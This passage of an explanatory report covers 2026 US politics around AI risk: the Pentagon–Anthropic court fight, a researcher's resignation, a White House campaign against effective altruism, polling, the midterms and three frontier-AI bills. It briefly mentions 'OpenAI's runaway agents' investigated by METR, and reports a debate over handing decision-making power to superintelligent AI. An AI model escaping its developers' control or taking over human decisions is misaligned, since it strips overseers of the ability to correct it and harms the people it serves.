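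The two rulings are partly compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), while Lin's decision protects the company's other business. But the courts disagree about whether officials acted for security reasons or in retaliation. In its petition, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted in late November that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads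 off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### A resignation, an appeal and a slogan

On September 8, while the appeals judges were still deciding, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. His posts turned a quarrel with one contractor into a national argument. Coxon had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Marc Andreessen's theory that fear is profitable would predict the opposite.

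Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". By September 13 the thread had 169 million views (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so many fewer people will have read it.

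Amodei then appealed for slower AI development on September 12, and rival executives endorsed his appeal. Tyler Johnston noted in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed the same idea in July.

Trump responded to the appeal on Monday, September 14. In the posts where he called AI risk a hoax, he compared it to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner reported. He told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that train AI models, that "the robots will not be taking over." Trump's comparison showed his supporters whom to distrust, but it did not address the hacking incidents behind the appeal.

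The same day, the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" appeared on the X account of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had negotiated with Amodei over the contract. The White House reposted it. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Michael and his colleagues were now using Hegseth's description of one company against anyone who wanted AI development to slow down.

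### The memo against Amodei

The following week a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, quote or describe these charges:

| Charge | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" | Largely true of funding and training. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were warning about AI before the movement existed. |
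| Amodei helped build the movement's network | He had close ties to it, but Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it. |
| It puts "foreigners over citizens" | Members generally count people equally wherever they live. Much of their money goes abroad because it saves more lives there. |
| It puts "shrimp over families" | Some members work on shrimp welfare. They argue that vast numbers of shrimp can matter a great deal, which is different from ranking a shrimp above a child. |
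| It puts "future hypothetical people over the living" | A fair criticism of the strongest forms of longtermism. Coxon, however, was warning about the next few years. |
| It puts "possible machine minds over Americans" | Some members, and Anthropic itself, study whether AI systems could have interests that matter. That does not amount to placing them above people. |

The adviser also called the movement fringe and cultish, and brought up abortion and veganism without connecting either to Amodei. The memo also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, once Anthropic's largest outside investor.

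Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser pointed to Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The connection predates Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it publicly disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. This shows that he was more than a distant sympathiser with effective altruism.

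Anthropic's people have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, said the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has denied being a member and often talks about AI's benefits. These statements may accurately describe how they see themselves, but Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, as Scribner noted. A reader may therefore suspect that the movement influenced Amodei's fears, though the fears could still be justified. Altman and Musk had endorsed his appeal without any comparable ties to Anthropic.

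Dislike of effective altruism extended beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

### Johnston's map of the backlash

Johnston tried to find out who was spreading these attacks online. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared. In one, posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and in another they tied AI safety to the "woke left". In others, they criticised METR, which had helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned and became much more common afterwards.

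Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with a stake in the outcome, including Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the "All-In" podcast, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and a few people on the left who thought the warnings were company hype.

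This is useful evidence of who took part but weaker evidence of a plan. Johnston looked for accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so he could not measure how common such views were across X. The sudden rise followed a thread with well over 100 million views, and one would expect a similar rise from people reacting separately to the same news. Evidence of shared instructions or payments would make a stronger case for a plan. Johnston acknowledged that safety groups are well funded, run their own campaigns, and deserve scrutiny too.

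Johnston is a party to the argument. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and he had suspected a similar campaign before. In January, his *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. His September method also resembles the one Mike Benz used on disinformation researchers, because both use a map of connections in place of proof that anyone directed the activity.

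### The administration's case

Trump's officials had serious reasons to resist a slowdown, and they stressed competition with China most. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones and paused for six months while China did not, the United States would lose its lead and some of its influence over how anyone uses the technology. Amodei was asking for slower progress rather than a halt, and he has long supported restrictions on selling chips to China, which would lengthen the American lead. The objection was still strong, because nobody had shown how to make China slow down too.

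Investment was another reason. Companies had committed enormous sums to data centres on the assumption that AI would keep improving, and a slowdown could hurt builders, lenders and anyone with a pension in the stock market. Public fear made the problem worse, because frightened towns refused to host data centres. But the campaign itself also threatened investment, because its main target was an American company preparing for a share sale that investors expected to be a record.

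The third reason was that an elected administration has a better claim to decide how much risk the country should accept. Voters cannot remove Amodei or the researchers whose estimates of extinction risk were widely reported, and Hegseth complained in February of "unelected tech executives". Safety advocates can accept this argument and answer that they want Congress to write the rules. In May, Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters had used nearly the same words, "unelected elites", to argue for testing the companies' models before release.

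Officials acted as if there was something to worry about. By September 30 Trump had signed a memorandum on an AI accord, according to *Trump administration misspells United States in AI memorandum* (Parks, 2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump may have wanted the group mainly to promote the technology, but his choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that promotion was not its only purpose.

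### What happened to the charge of censorship

Most of the September accusations were old. In 2023, Andreessen had compared people who feared AI to an apocalyptic cult, and critics had been tracing the donors' money since that year. Sacks again accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. The complaints about effective altruists' concern for foreigners, shrimp and machine minds were newer to Republican politics. They were about whose interests count, and the views they described could offend a voter who had no opinion about AI.

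The charge of censorship, which had first made many conservatives suspicious of the word "safety", had nearly disappeared. Trump and Hegseth did not raise it in their February posts, and Curi and Caputo do not report it among the memo's charges. One likely reason is that Amodei and Coxon were talking about how fast companies should build AI, which has little to do with what a chatbot may say. The word "woke" remained in use as a general term for the other side.

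Free speech had also become awkward for the government. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which had argued against AI regulation before Jordan's subcommittee in 2024, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. A court in San Francisco accepted its argument that officials were punishing a critic, but a court in Washington did not.

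## September–December 2026: effects on opinion, elections and law

In the September campaign, Trump called AI risk a hoax, and his officials blamed effective altruists for spreading it. This told Republican voters whom to believe about AI. Political scientists call such a signal a party cue, and people without settled views on a subject often follow one. Opinion on AI was still unsettled enough to change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% in February–March to 54% in June–July, based on interviews with largely the same panel of Americans.

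### Polls before and after September

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to the ideal test of the campaign, which would have asked Republicans the same question in August and again in October. It reported on September 30 that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The campaign evidently did not reassure the public as a whole. But the question was about daily life rather than catastrophe, and a national figure can hide opposite shifts in the two parties.

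Other pollsters asked different questions at different times. Before September, Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Most Republicans already said too little, and slightly more said so in the summer, though the rise was small enough to be chance. In March YouGov asked, without naming AI, whether people worried that "a technology" would end the human race. Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reported an April poll in which 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

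The best-known September figure comes from a Politico poll, for which a London firm questioned 2,064 adults online on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Forlini cited this as a sign that fear of AI had grown since the attacks on effective altruism began. The poll is weak evidence of such growth, because Forlini gave no earlier result for comparison and Trump posted his "hoax" remarks midway through the polling. "Moderate" is also vague, since one person might mean a 5% chance by it and another 30%.

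Three later polls give figures by party. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that began the day after Trump's posts, asked whether people put safety or innovation first. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) measured how many people thought AI's risks were "very serious". The AP-NORC poll, run by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of development. Labow summarised its results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

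| Dates in 2026 | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–March 20 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| March | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| June 16–July 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
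| September 13–15 | Politico, in The Express Tribune, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| September 13–15 | The same poll | Pause AI development | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) |
| September 15–16 | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| September 18–21 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
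| September 24–28 | Labow, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

### Did Republicans move apart from Democrats?

The gap between the parties in these polls ranges from 7 to 24 points and depends more on the question than on the date. It was 24 points on Annenberg's question about regulation in the spring, long before the "hoax" posts, and 22 points on AP-NORC's question about speed two weeks after them. Democrats were more worried every time, but majorities of Republicans or Trump voters still saw a moderate risk of extinction, put safety first and thought AI was moving too fast.

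Over a longer period, the two sides did diverge. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Two explanations fit those numbers. Conservatives may have kept their opinion while liberals reacted to more powerful AI and to a Republican president who was promoting it. Or conservatives would also have become more worried if Andreessen, Sacks and Trump had not spent those years telling them that the fear came from their opponents. In that case, the attacks succeeded by holding back a rise in concern rather than causing a fall. Two surveys three years apart cannot show which explanation is right, and September alone does not account for the change under either one.

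*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found signs that the partisan gap over regulating AI had been shrinking among politicians a few years earlier. It compared surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less willing than Democrats to regulate AI, but most of the Republicans supported regulation by the second survey.

Republican voters did not all adopt Trump's position on AI either. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of the way he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure and might still be persuaded by a longer campaign. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reported that Trump voters were also split on what to do, with 44% wanting a pause and 40% wanting companies to keep building powerful systems.

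The administration's own arguments did not win wide support. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and puts disapproval of Trump's record on AI at 67%. In Politico's poll, 26% of adults accepted the theory that executives talk of extinction to advertise their products, while about half thought the executives believed what they were saying.

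Support for rules was broader than support for a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% did not. Even if all of those opponents had been Republicans, they would have been only about a third of the party's supporters. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations.

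The campaign had to compete with the news that provoked it. Johnston cited Blue Rose Research polling that suggested AI had gained more importance for the public in one week of September than in the previous year. He still thought the attacks were working "in many ways", noting that politicians and the White House were repeating them. This is evidence that the attacks influenced officials, who follow X closely, but not that they influenced voters.

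### The effect of the word

*Trump and AI* used the disputed word "safety" in its question, and Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73% to 18%, so they had not come to dislike the word in general. But a voter who hears "safety" from a pollster may think of seat belts or of a chatbot that talks to children, and might react differently to "AI safety" as the name of a movement with donors and lobbyists.

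The "safety" label might even appeal to conservatives. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, hypothesized that Republicans might accept moderation done in the name of safety because it fits conservative language about security and protection. The hypothesis concerned the moderation of speech, not tests for dangerous abilities.

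None of these surveys isolates the effect of the word, but an experiment could. Researchers would describe one rule, such as government testing of powerful models before release, to randomly chosen groups of Republicans. One group would read that it was an AI safety rule, another that it was an AI security rule, and a third would also learn that effective altruists supported it. Since the rule would be the same, any difference in support would come from the label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two labels, the researchers would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group, or 4,800 in all. By comparison, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults of every party.

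### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Chow said anger over data centres helped them. The AI industry's political groups gained little. Leading the Future, the network that favours light regulation, spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and lost its largest competitive race, in South Carolina.

Public First, the opposing network, which wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing, could not claim much more success than its rival. It called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But its most expensive candidate, Alex Bores, had lost a primary in June, and most of the Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races were defeated, according to a Fortune tally that Stan reported. If voters had been choosing between the two networks' policies, the Republicans whom Public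 First supported should have done better than those its rival supported.

Larger claims about the AI industry's defeat depend on counting cryptocurrency's losses too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million the two industries spent over the whole election. Its biggest loss was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

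Win rates are no better a guide, because any network can produce an impressive record by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto network, boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White later found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

There are stronger reasons not to credit the Democratic victory to AI. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and 61% of likely voters in *Trump and AI* disapproved of Trump. Voters were also pessimistic about the economy, and few were voting on AI, at least before September. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In that survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it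 as one of their two most important issues.

Voters also had not decided which party would handle AI better. In a July report, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI. Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge, but a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant one. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

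The ballot measures on data centres are cleaner evidence, since people were voting on a policy and not a candidate. Voters sided against the centres in 40 of 41. But the places that held these votes were probably hostile already, and opponents talked about electricity bills and water. The results show that the administration had failed to make AI popular, but not that voters shared Jacob Coxon's fears. Politicians could draw a lesson from the results without knowing whether voters shared those fears. Sledge reported before the election that the super PACs were changing tactics because of hostility from both parties, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

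### Three bills in December

By December 4, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it arrange evaluations of powerful models, and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how far they go beyond that.

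- Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act. Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when a model did something unintended that harmed an outsider, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grew. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

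The names containing "frontier" and "monitor" avoid the contested word, but the most demanding proposal uses it in its title and still has a Republican supporter. The three do not include the Senate bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had been negotiating, which some people had thought most likely to pass.

The original FRONTIER Act had appealed to business-friendly Republicans because it replaced state rules. None of these bills would override stronger state laws, so safety advocates got stronger bills but had a harder time finding Republican votes.

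The charge of censorship has little basis in these proposals, because they deal with what a model can do and not with the opinions it may express. A libertarian could still reasonably object that officials who can block a company's product can also pressure the company on other matters. Trump's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical worry, which is a good argument for letting courts review any decision to block a model. The charge of effective altruism is easier to reuse, since it concerns the people behind a bill and critics can make it without reading the text. When opponents argue that existing liability law is enough, as some did in September, sponsors can at least answer with evidence.

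The bills will lapse when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic majorities will make hearings and votes easier to arrange. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the bills will still need Republican votes to become law without his agreement.

Trump's own language had softened by then. In early December he conceded that the technology needed a little care, but he did not withdraw his remark about a hoax or propose a binding rule. The election and the polls may have influenced him, but so may the summer's hacking incidents or advice from his intelligence officials.

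### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November, people who wanted stricter limits on AI attacked effective altruists. Williams thought the movement was too willing to hand the future to machines and wanted "humanists" to lead the opposition instead. In the same magazine, AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagined a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

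Utilitarians judge an action by the total well-being it produces. Suppose a computer could run a thousand happy minds on the resources that support one person. A strict utilitarian who counted those minds equally would have to prefer them to the person. Other utilitarians can reply that nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is happy, and that a mistake would be permanent, which is a strong reason to keep people in charge. Hendrycks's objection therefore applies more to people who are confident about machine consciousness than to others who think it matters.

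The dispute spread to the AI companies on November 25, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited Dario Amodei's earlier remarks about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's AI chief, publicly defended keeping humans in charge without naming Anthropic. Both led competing AI efforts and stood to gain from the comparison, though Wang and Hendrycks had written about the dangers of superintelligence in 2025.

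Anthropic answered that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern a society from letting it perform a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's distinction is sound for driving a car but harder to maintain as the tasks grow, because a government that lets AI draft its budgets, assess its intelligence and choose its targets may have given up most of its decisions without voting to do so.

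Hendrycks's complaint resembles a line in the September memo that accused effective altruists of putting "possible machine minds over Americans". The memo used that accusation as a reason to ignore calls for a slowdown, whereas Hendrycks feared that people with such views would build the machines.
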